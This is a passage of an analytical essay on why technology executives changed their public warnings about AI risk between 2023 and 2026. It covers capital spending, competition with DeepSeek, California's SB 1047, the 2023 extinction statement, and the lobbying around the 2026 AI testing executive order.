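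Google's accounts show how the spending might influence a chief executive. In 2025 its operations generated $164.7 billion in cash, and it spent $91.5 billion on capital projects. It expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion on them in 2026, more than all the cash its operations generated the year before. In the third quarter of 2026 its free cash flow, the cash left over after capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion, although a European fine and a stock of chips for sale accounted for some of that. Google has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

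The equipment also ages quickly. About 65 percent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went to servers and networking gear, which the company expects to last about six years. These machines cost roughly $33 billion and lose more than $5 billion of their value every year, whether or not anyone uses them. If a regulator held back a new model for six months, some of this equipment would earn less than planned. A chief executive who publicly says such a delay might be wise invites investors to ask how the company will pay for its infrastructure.

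This argument has limits even at Google. As Platformonomics points out, the same servers support Search, YouTube and the cloud business, so delaying one model would not leave them idle. Google was also spending more than ever when Google DeepMind's Hassabis published his case for regulation in the summer of 2026. But the timing fits the argument fairly well in Pichai's case. Google's capital spending had been flat or falling for a few years before it jumped by 63 percent in 2024, the year his emphasis visibly moved from rules to opportunity.

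Meta fits the spending explanation less well. It spent 44 percent of its revenue on capital projects in 2025, the highest share of the four companies, and it has no large cloud business to help pay for them. Yet Zuckerberg said slightly more about danger that year, when spending alone should have led him to say less.

### Competitors and DeepSeek

Competition had also become fiercer well before the election. In the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Google's management declared a "code red", Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and Musk began planning his own AI company. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes the industry's mood as "fear of missing out". Pichai told the Paris summit in 2025 that missing out could be the biggest risk.

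The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China* (2025) argues that tech executives had a clear financial interest in describing AI as a race between nations. It describes their reactions to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and had cost far less to train. Nvidia's shares later fell 17 percent in a day, which wiped out nearly $600 billion of market value. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had thought the United States was two or three years ahead, and now spoke of a turning point.

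They did have an interest, perhaps a more pressing one than the article suggests. DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese model, cast doubt on whether American companies needed hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Anyone who presented it as a national threat could answer that the country needed to build more. Within weeks, the largest American companies were saying they would spend even more than expected on AI infrastructure, according to the Financial Times' *Big Tech is moving on from the DeepSeek shock*.

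DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration, so it is nearly impossible to separate their effects on what executives said in the following weeks. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. But DeepSeek cannot have started the talk of a race, because Altman had published his op-ed on democratic and authoritarian AI six months earlier. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, in the week of the inauguration, executives were already calling for more data centers and the right balance on regulation to stay ahead of China. Ruth Porat, the president of Google's parent company, put the American lead in models at "probably a year-plus". Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley’s Assumptions About AI Costs* (2025) reports that executives made this case in private conversations as well as on panels. That is only mild evidence against the idea that they were hiding their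 fears, because conversations that reach a reporter are not very private.

Fear of China also does not require executives to stay silent about AI's dangers. Amodei responded to DeepSeek by calling for tighter controls on chip exports, and he kept warning about AI.

### Regulation becomes a real prospect

When Altman proposed licenses in May 2023, no American licensing bill was close to passing, so OpenAI risked very little by proposing them. The following year, California's legislature approved Senate Bill 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill, citing the burden on the state's AI companies and the risk that the law would overlook smaller but equally dangerous models.

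Air Street Press' essay *Vibe shifts* connects the fight over the bill to the change of tone. According to the essay, the big technology companies either opposed the bill or lobbied hard to weaken it, and watching fears of extinction turn into legislation "likely made companies sit up and rethink". The firm behind the essay invests in AI startups, so it has its own reasons to dislike such laws, but the sequence of events is right.

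The fight over Senate Bill 1047 is probably the best evidence for the commercial explanation. These companies were resisting a safety bill in a Democratic state with a Democratic governor while Biden was president, which a wish to please Trump explains poorly. The fight does not show that the bill made the companies stop talking about danger, since an executive can admit a risk and still dislike a particular remedy. But Altman and Smith reversed their positions on remedies, and commercial motives plausibly explain that reversal and fit its timing.

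Air Street Press also argues that politics played a part. As Trump's return became more likely, it says, companies hurried to present themselves as champions of American values, and it was a bad time to seem opposed to faster technological progress. By the second half of 2024, commercial and political motives both favored the change, which is largely why they are hard to separate.

### The claim that the 2023 warnings were strategic

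Some critics think the warnings of 2023 were themselves a commercial tactic. If the critics are right, Altman dropped the warnings in 2025 because they were no longer useful as a sales pitch, not because he was suppressing a fear.

Much of the suspicion concerns the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which more than 300 people, including Altman, signed in May 2023. It puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman had earlier criticized a longer open letter, which asked for a pause in training, for missing "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, observed that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced. He thought the lack of detail was the attraction, because signing made the technology sound powerful while avoiding "any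 concrete actions that could limit the A.I. leaders’ future options". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave a more innocent reason for keeping it short, which was that people might object to small details in a longer text.

Other critics add that fear of future catastrophe attracts investment, and that it lets a few executives dominate the debate while they neglect the harm AI is already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) examined this argument premise by premise and found it largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the paper found no evidence that talk of extinction was the cause. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. The paper also noted that executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played risks down,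 and that frightening the public is a dangerous way to avoid regulation. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the pause letter, so the paper is not neutral, but these points hold up well enough.

But Swoboda and colleagues mostly examined how talk of extinction affects public debate. Their analysis leaves the question of motive open, because an executive could have used such talk as a tactic even if it didn't work.

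Large companies fought Senate Bill 1047, although in Air Street Press's view it would have hurt the developers of open models. This is good evidence against the regulatory capture theory, suggested by Vance and Sacks, that large companies wanted safety rules in order to crush smaller competitors. Companies with that aim should have welcomed the bill. Their opposition is still consistent with Meyer's milder suspicion, because a person who endorses caution only while it remains abstract would also have fought the bill.

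Altman's history is hard to explain by cynicism alone. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed and when he had no AI product to promote, he wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023, still a year before Trump's election, he told an interviewer that he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct and that "it's going to be great". Taking the two statements together, he seems to have believed a good part of what he said, found it useful for a while, and grown more cheerful as his company grew.

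The theory that warnings of extinction are marketing explains little about the six big-tech companies. If such warnings were good marketing, Nadella, Jassy, Huang and Zuckerberg would probably have tried them, but they did not.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Settled convictions may explain the change, since few powerful executives ever joined in the warnings about AI risk. Of the 19 executives and investors on Pérez-Urbina's list, only Musk signed the pause letter of March 2023. Pérez-Urbina interprets this as a sign that the other 18 already disagreed with the prevailing concern about safety.

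Declining to sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was weak evidence of what anyone believed, because the letter asked for so much. It called on every laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. Developers would use the time to agree on safety procedures that made their systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". A person could be terrified of AI and still think the pause unworkable, or expect competitors to cheat.

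Amodei and Hassabis, two of the most persistent voices on catastrophic risk, are among the 18 who did not sign. The signatures show only who was willing to endorse a particular policy. Musk signed at around the time he was planning his own AI company, so his signature does not show that he was willing to follow the policy himself.

The extinction statement two months later is a better guide to belief, since people could sign it without agreeing to do anything. At least five of the 19 signed it: Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, and Suleyman, who then ran the startup Inflection AI. Other signatories included James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The list displayed by the Center for AI Safety does not include the head of any of the six big-tech companies. Nobody from Meta signed, according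 to Meyer, and nobody from Amazon, according to CIO Dive (2023).

This roughly fits the conviction explanation, in which the heads of specialized AI laboratories were worried enough to sign and the heads of the giant companies were not. But senior people at Google and Microsoft signed even though their chief executives did not. Nadella may have disagreed with his chief technology officer about the danger, or he may have agreed but thought that a chief executive's signature would commit the whole company.

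### What Zuckerberg, Huang and others had said earlier

Zuckerberg's doubts are the oldest. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". In a July 2017 live broadcast, he said he did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called it "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited" (Fortune, 2017). By the end of 2024, Zuckerberg had softened a little, saying that nothing the field was working on "in the next year" came close to that kind of risk, which leaves room for concern about later years.

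Zuckerberg's opinion was therefore about a decade old when he went to Mar-a-Lago, so he can't have adopted it for Trump. It may still have been partly commercial. Metz writes that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with their sudden push into AI. A sincere belief and a business interest can reinforce each other for years, and the person who holds the belief may not know how much the interest shaped it.

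Huang was just as dismissive before the election. In a New Yorker profile of November 2023, he said that he had never once worried about the technology. "I know how it works, so there's nothing there," he said, and compared it to a microwave oven. But the same profile describes a public event at which he acknowledged concerns about "doomsday AIs" and insisted that no AI should be able to learn "without a human in the loop". These remarks suggest that he saw some danger. Nvidia sells the chips, so Huang also had a strong commercial interest in people not worrying about AI.

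The other heads said less, but most of it points the same way:

- **Nadella** told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast.
- **Bezos** said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord killing everyone was "overhyped".
- **Jassy** wrote to Amazon's shareholders in April 2024 about the benefits of AI and did not mention extinction.
- **Cook**, when a television interviewer asked him about extinction in June 2023, called for regulation and did not answer the question.

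Pichai is the exception. In an extra segment of his 60 Minutes interview in April 2023, he said the downside was "at some point, that humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". The program's narrator suggested he meant control over disinformation and fake images, so it is unclear how large a danger he had in mind. If he meant the words literally, he is the only big-tech head who voiced a fear of catastrophe and then left it out of his major speeches. He had already left it out of his United Nations speech in September 2024, before the election, so the election can't be the whole reason.

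Most of the six, then, had little catastrophic risk language to mute. The conviction explanation fits Altman's and Smith's reversals on licensing much less well, unless they had changed their minds. Air Street Press argues that many of the most alarming predictions of 2023 had not come true by late 2024 and that much of the new safety research wasn't very frightening, so an executive might sincerely have become less worried. But Altman told the Senate in 2025 that AI of roughly human ability was only a few years away, and someone who expects powerful AI sooner would not usually see less need for protection from it.

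### The same turn in other countries

If commercial and technical change were driving the shift, it should also appear outside the United States, and in 2025 it did. In 2023 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, had backed a code of conduct that asked developers to test for biological threats and for models that could replicate themselves. Kraus found that their 2025 statement on AI and prosperity does not contain the word "safety". The declaration from that year's Paris summit mentions safety three times, according to The Week's *The AI arms race*, which also quotes the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announcing that "Europe is open for AI and for business". The Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm from AI. Britain kept delaying its AI legislation, published a plan for AI opportunities, and renamed its AI Safety Institute the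 AI Security Institute.

One reply is that Washington helped to cause this. Kraus, who used to work for an AI policy advocacy group, calls the change of administration a major factor. Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, and his officials lobbied against Europe's AI Act. Foreign leaders who were already quarreling with him over trade and Ukraine had little reason to start another argument about AI safety. Some of their earlier caution had also come from Washington. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, said the G7 code was "built heavily upon" promises that companies had made to the Biden White House, so it lost its main sponsor when Biden left.

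France's change of position is the best answer to that reply. In 2022 its government proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models. By late 2023, a year before the American election, it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules and asking for voluntary self-regulation instead. In between, the French startup Mistral had raised 105 million euros. Mistral's co-founder Cédric O, a former minister and an early member of President Macron's party, warned that the cost of complying with the AI Act "could kill Mistral". The French government stopped supporting strict rules because it had a domestic AI company to protect, not because of Trump.

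The British case is more doubtful. In 2023 Britain promised to study bias and misinformation, but after Vance's speech in Paris the government renamed its institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This looks a lot like a response to Vance's complaints about censorship. The French case suggests that the turn would have come without Trump, and the British case suggests that he influenced its timing and vocabulary.

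Foreign governments are also an imperfect comparison because American technology companies lobby them too. Kraus thinks lobbying by companies much richer than Mistral probably helped move the international debate away from risk. To that extent, European ministers were responding to the same executives whose behavior the comparison is supposed to help explain.

### Predictions that political alignment does not share

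If commercial motives explain the change, executives should resist costly rules in Sacramento and Brussels as readily as in Washington, whichever party proposes them. Their warnings should return when silence hurts business more than speaking, for example when customers grow afraid of the products or unclear rules delay releases, even if the president still dislikes the warnings. They should be especially reserved in front of investors. In the earnings calls of October 2026, Fitzgerald counted no mentions of "superintelligence" at either Amazon or Google. Apple needed Trump's help with tariffs but was not among the giant spenders on data centers, so Cook has a strong political reason to keep quiet about AI's dangers and a weaker commercial one. However, he has never said much about the subject, so he is not a useful test of the two explanations.

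The conviction explanation predicts much less movement. Executives who dismissed catastrophe in 2017 or 2023 should have kept dismissing it in the spring of 2026, when the White House became alarmed and agreeing with officials would have meant sounding worried. Those who were frightened in 2023 should keep saying so under a hostile president, even when they lose contracts for it. Any who change their minds should do so after a model does something new, and should tell colleagues in private at about the same time as they tell the public.

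## The case that the industry shaped the administration

The political, commercial and conviction explanations all start from the White House's hostility to "AI safety" and explain how executives responded to it. The industry influence explanation is that much of that hostility came from technology executives and investors. If so, company heads who agreed with the White House in 2025 were not yielding to it, because it had adopted the views of people like them.

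A few investors clearly had a large say in AI policy, but it is harder to show that the heads of the big technology companies changed what the government did. The best test came in the spring of 2026, when officials began to want more testing of AI models and some people in the industry tried to stop them.

### Investors in and around the White House

Sacks came to the White House from venture capital, and he co-hosts a popular podcast, *All-In*. Sriram Krishnan, who became a senior adviser on AI policy, had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's co-founder, Marc Andreessen, had rejected the whole case for caution in his 2023 manifesto, though Krishnan did not necessarily share his views. Vance had also worked in venture capital.

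Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, describes Sacks as an "accelerationist" who believes that any federal regulation will harm American innovation and delay AI's benefits, and that the race with China may be existential. According to Platformer, Sacks also argued for looser limits on selling AI chips to China, as Nvidia's Huang wanted. Sacks's podcast was one of the two hosts of the July 2025 event where Trump announced his AI Action Plan. Later that year, a draft order against state AI laws leaked. Nguyen, in *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws*, calls the draft a power play by Sacks to become the gatekeeper of American AI policy. Trump signed an order on the subject that December.

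The evidence shows that the investors had access to the president and agreed with him, but it doesn't show who persuaded whom. In late 2023, more than a year before Sacks or Krishnan took office, Trump had promised to cancel Biden's AI order, and he may have hired them because they already thought as he did. His wealthy supporters also didn't all think alike. Musk, the biggest donor among them, had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

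### Mythos and the testing agreements

Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026. Earlier models could find weaknesses in software but struggled to tell whether an attacker could use them. Mythos could combine several zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's makers) into a sophisticated attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws. It kept Mythos from the public and shared it with the government and a small group of companies so that they could fix their software first.

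Officials took this seriously. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to its model from roughly 50 companies to 120, Platformer reported, and the National Security Agency (NSA) used the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. Meanwhile, the administration was defending in court its decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

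The government's alarm began with a company's tests of its own model and its decision to hold that model back. This is also industry influence, though it pushed policy in the opposite direction from Sacks. The company's building of a dangerous model did more to interest the White House in such models than years of open letters had done.

On May 5, CAISI announced its early-access agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often hand over versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see a model's underlying capabilities, and some of the testing can take place in classified settings. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Trump's policies. Axios'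 *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach.

CAISI's new director, Chris Fall, had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee whom officials reportedly pushed out after four days. Within a week of the announcement, Rozen, a Reuters reporter, found that the Commerce Department had removed the details from its website.

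These agreements fit the political alignment explanation reasonably well for Google and Microsoft, since both companies cooperated once the government wanted testing. But the agreements were voluntary, and the companies gave up little by signing them. The agreements also let each company learn before a launch what officials might object to.

### The draft order

The day after the announcement, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order under which developers would release models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the market until its maker shows it is safe, so Hassett was describing something stricter than anything in Biden's order. Treasury Secretary Scott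 Bessent said the government's "charge" was "maintaining safety" (The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026)). That same Wednesday, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", which many people took as a rebuke to Hassett.

Sacks had left his post in March but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. He said on television that the real problem was Chinese and other models, which would gain advanced hacking abilities within six months. He thought the government should strengthen American computer systems and leave American AI companies alone.

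The draft that came out of these arguments was much milder than Hassett's version. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the leaked text. Most of it concerned the government's own computer security, and the part about AI companies worked like this:

1. Within 60 days, several agencies would create classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
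2. A developer could ask the government whether a model it was building met that definition.
3. If the model did, the developer could give the government access to it for up to 90 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer would together choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get the model early to prepare their defenses.

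The text set this access at 90 days before the trusted partners received the model, so the public might have had to wait longer than 90 days. News reports usually described it as access 90 days before public release.

The draft explicitly ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In that respect it was weaker than Biden's order, which had compelled companies to report test results. But the draft would give officials access to the model itself for up to three months, and a company might reasonably have found that harder to accept than reporting results, even if it had volunteered.

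The industry was divided. OpenAI and Anthropic both favored the draft, according to Kahn. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026), in Politico, quotes OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, in favor of innovating "in concert with the government", and reports that industry officials wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. A senior White House official later told Politico that all the companies had agreed to abide by the voluntary review, according to The Daily Beast's *Rift Emerges Inside White House Over AI Regulation*.

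Trump's own supporters were pushing the other way. Steve Bannon, his former strategist, and more than 60 other allies signed a letter that week asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such testing, 79 percent of Republican voters favored government testing. The exact figure deserves some caution, but if Trump had listened only to his voters, he would probably have signed.

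### The phone calls of May 20 and 21

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of" the order and that it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China.

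The reports agree about Sacks. Officials had briefed him that week and thought he could accept the draft. On Wednesday night he began to object, and on Thursday morning he called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it", an official told Cai and colleagues.

The accounts conflict over when Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that both men spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, in time to influence him. Semafor reported that they and Sacks persuaded the White House to drop the order, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in Vance's office. The Washington Post's account, reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026), contains both versions. It first says that last-minute calls from industry leaders helped persuade Trump not to sign.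 It later quotes one source as saying that Trump postponed the signing after talking to Sacks and others, spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg later on Thursday, and then told his staff that the order could not go forward.

Musk wrote that the story was false, that he still did not know what was in the order, and that Trump had spoken to him only "after declining to sign". Meta likewise said that Zuckerberg had talked to the president only afterwards (Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*). These denials are self-interested, but so are anonymous accounts from officials who had just lost an argument. The Post's source also supports the denials on timing. It is fairly safe to say that Sacks stopped the signing and that Zuckerberg and Musk talked to Trump at about that time, but nobody has established that those conversations changed Trump's mind.

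The delay also has less dramatic explanations. Four people told Cai and colleagues that it was partly due to company heads who could not come at short notice, and SiliconANGLE names Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg among the absentees. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted", "doomers" being a mocking name for people who fear catastrophe from AI. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the second remark to Sacks, but Axios does not name its source. If Trump disliked the idea from the start, Sacks only had to give him a reason to follow his instincts.

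According to the Post, Sacks said that reviews would slow innovation and help China, and that they could hold up small updates to existing models. Officials answered that minor updates would not have to wait. He warned that a later administration might abuse the system, and they pointed out that the order would not bind a later president anyway. His best argument was that a voluntary review could become compulsory in practice. The draft's ban on licensing did not fully answer this, because a company may not feel free to refuse a government that can hurt it in other ways. He was at least partly right, since by July OpenAI and Anthropic were normally waiting for the government's go-ahead before a wide release.

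Görgen (2026) argues in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that personal access to Trump counted for more than weeks of work by the officials responsible. That was a fair description of May 21, but the result lasted only twelve days.

### The order Trump signed in June

On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), without a public ceremony. The order is nearly identical to the earlier version. The NSA still decides which models count, the government still helps to choose the trusted partners, and the ban on mandatory licensing remains. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, lists two notable differences. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the Commerce Secretary gained a formal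 place in the consultations.

Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who used to be Vance's counsel, called the order a "minor win" for the technology industry. He thought Sacks had perhaps "won the battle of delaying the executive order, but he lost the war". Sacks claimed a larger victory. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quotes him calling the shorter period "a game changer", because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. He also praised the order for forbidding a licensing regime, although the draft he had objected to forbade it in the same words.

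Both men have a point. Sixty days matter a lot to a company that releases a new model every few months, and 30 is much closer to the 14 that the industry asked for than to the original 90. But if the industry had controlled the policy, there would probably have been no order, or one that let the companies decide which of their models were dangerous. The industry's allies could delay the government and bargain with it, but they could not make it ignore Mythos.

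The government's new concern was also narrow. The order decides which models it covers by their "advanced cyber capabilities". That test does not mention biological weapons or loss of human control, and the word "safety" does not appear in the order. An executive could support all of it without saying anything Vance had ridiculed in Paris.

Large companies kept their privileged place in the discussions. By early August, officials had gone over their framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but refused to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, described critics' worry that Washington might be "quietly deciding who gets a head start". This worry resembles Vance's earlier complaint about safety rules that favor incumbents, but it concerns meetings held by his own administration.

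### Zuckerberg's resistance

The timing of Zuckerberg's May call is disputed, so his later conduct is better evidence. The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) reports that in late June Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement to let the government test its models, and that officials were pressing it by email. Meta said it expected to sign soon.

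In July, Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a national AI standards body that the industry would pay for and the federal government would oversee. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises stockbrokers. Amodei wanted a tougher regulator, a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a release (Axios). Sacks preferred voluntary ratings, like those Hollywood gives its films.

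In an August essay, Zuckerberg argued that a policy delaying a model by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership". He also discussed the regulator with Trump by phone. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* relays two versions of that call from Politico. A senior White House official said that Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another person said that Trump had called Zuckerberg, who asked only that the new body's members share the president's light-touch approach. The Next Web presents the call as part of a pattern in which industry contact turns binding rules into voluntary ones. It wrongly cites the 90-day review as an example; that review was voluntary from the start.

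Political alignment does not easily explain Zuckerberg's behavior. He had courted Trump more openly than most tech executives. If he took his views on AI from the government, he should have welcomed testing in the spring of 2026, as OpenAI did. Instead he was slow to accept it and argued publicly against delays. Conviction and commercial interest both explain his behavior better, given his long-standing doubts about catastrophe and Meta's heavy spending on AI.

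The alignment explanation could still hold, however, because the White House was divided and Trump himself disliked regulation more than Bessent or Hassett did. An executive who told Trump that a review might slow America down was agreeing with him. This explanation fits Meta's delay in June less well, because by then Trump had signed the order and his officials were asking Meta to comply.

The episode also concerns a rule, and the disputed conversations were private. A company head can oppose a 90-day review while warning the public about hackers, or support one while saying nothing, so the calls are weak evidence of why Altman and Smith had changed their public language a year earlier. Industry influence also cannot explain that change by itself. Even if executives and investors gave the White House its views in 2025, that would not explain why Altman and Smith wanted licenses in 2023.

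None of these accounts names Pichai, Nadella, Jassy, Cook or Huang among the people who spoke to Trump that week. Google and Microsoft had signed testing agreements by then. Their chief executives may have welcomed the review, disliked it, or waited to see which side of the White House would win.

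## Who went on warning in 2025, where, and at what cost

These executives all dealt with the same president in 2025, but some kept warning about AI. The heads of AI research at Google and Microsoft called human control of advanced systems an unsolved problem, while the companies' chief executives seldom raised it. Anthropic's Amodei warned more loudly than any of them and made enemies in the White House. Under the political alignment explanation, the people who needed the most from officials should have said the least about AI risk. The record only partly fits this, because most of the people who warned in 2025 had also been warning in 2023.

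### Seven speakers

Seven statements from 2025 give an idea of the range:

| Speaker | Occasion | Most serious danger he discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Magazine interview, spring | Misuse of AI, and losing control of it |
| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI) | Essay on Microsoft's site, November | Losing control of systems that improve themselves |
| Sundar Pichai (Google) | Podcast, June | The end of civilization, which the host had raised |
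| Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | Podcast, February | Systems "out of control", in reply to questions |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | Open letter, July | Unspecified "novel safety concerns" |
| Andy Jassy (Amazon) | Letter to shareholders, April | None, apart from falling behind competitors |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | Press briefing, June | Some jobs becoming obsolete |

Hassabis attended the Paris summit where Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety". In an interview there, reported in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. Vance drew the opposite conclusion. Hassabis also wanted rules, but thought they would work only if most countries agreed to them. He was pessimistic about that, given how poorly countries had cooperated on climate change. He also praised diversity in research teams, in the same week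 that Pichai replaced the word "inclusive" in his summit speech.

That spring, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, an interview for TIME, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis for his worst-case scenario. Hassabis worried that individuals or rogue nations might use AI for harm, such as finding toxins instead of cures, and that people might fail to keep control of AI systems as these became more autonomous. He said the second danger would require safeguards that a capable, self-improving system could not remove. When Perrigo asked whether AI would seek power and deceive people by default, Hassabis replied that experts disagreed so much that nobody could yet put a number on it. He said control might turn out to be easier than the pessimists expected, but "there's still significant risk".

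In December Hassabis told a business audience in San Francisco about "catastrophic outcomes" such as cyberattacks on energy and water systems, which he thought were "probably almost already happening now" (Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025)). By then the administration's list of AI dangers included hacking but not loss of control. Three interviews are too few to show whether Hassabis shifted over the year toward the risks the administration recognized, and any such shift was brief. In July 2026 he proposed a standards body with the power to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

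Suleyman gave the longest warning from inside a big-tech company that year. On November 6, he announced a new research team at Microsoft in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) and explained why its task was so hard. He wrote that developers have to contain a superintelligence, meaning secure and control it, and also align it, which he defined as making it care enough about people not to harm them. Because such a system would keep improving itself, they would have to keep doing both forever. Every company, startup and government working on it would have to succeed too. He wrote that he had met nobody with a "reassuring answer" to how anyone could guarantee this.

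His own answer was to build systems for particular fields, such as medical diagnosis, and limit their autonomy. He admitted that less careful developers might move faster and said it was time to consider what "norms and laws" should apply. In December he promised that Microsoft would stop developing any system with "the potential to run away from us", as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) reported.

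Suleyman mixed these warnings with reassurance. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". But he also said "We are accelerationists" in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), and added that his team would pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to improve themselves. His essay had described that property as very difficult to contain. Journalists also use the word "accelerationist" for Sacks, so the label may have been useful to a Microsoft executive in 2025, though it may equally have been an honest description of a man who has spent his career building AI.

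### What their chief executives said

Pichai's clearest statement came in June 2025, four months after his Paris speech. The podcast host Lex Fridman put the chance that AI would destroy civilization at about 10 percent and asked for Pichai's own figure. *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* records that Pichai gave no number but said "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He was still optimistic because, he argued, everyone would share an interest in preventing the danger if it became great enough, and people who agree on a goal can achieve almost anything.

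The argument has an obvious weakness, because people can unite against a danger only if somebody warns them in time, and the head of Google is well placed to do that. Still, this was a plainer admission than his ambiguous 2023 remark about losing control, and he made it with Trump in office. He had left the subject out of his prepared speech but answered when someone outside politics raised it.

Nadella did much the same in February. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked whether he expected superhuman intelligence during his time as chief executive. Nadella said that an AI takeoff, in which systems rapidly improve beyond human control, "may be a real problem", but he thought "the real problem will be in the courts" first. He argued that no society would let a person escape blame by saying that the AI did it, so no company could release a system it couldn't control. Patel objected that some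 other country might have looser laws. Nadella answered that the world already knows how to deal with rogue states.

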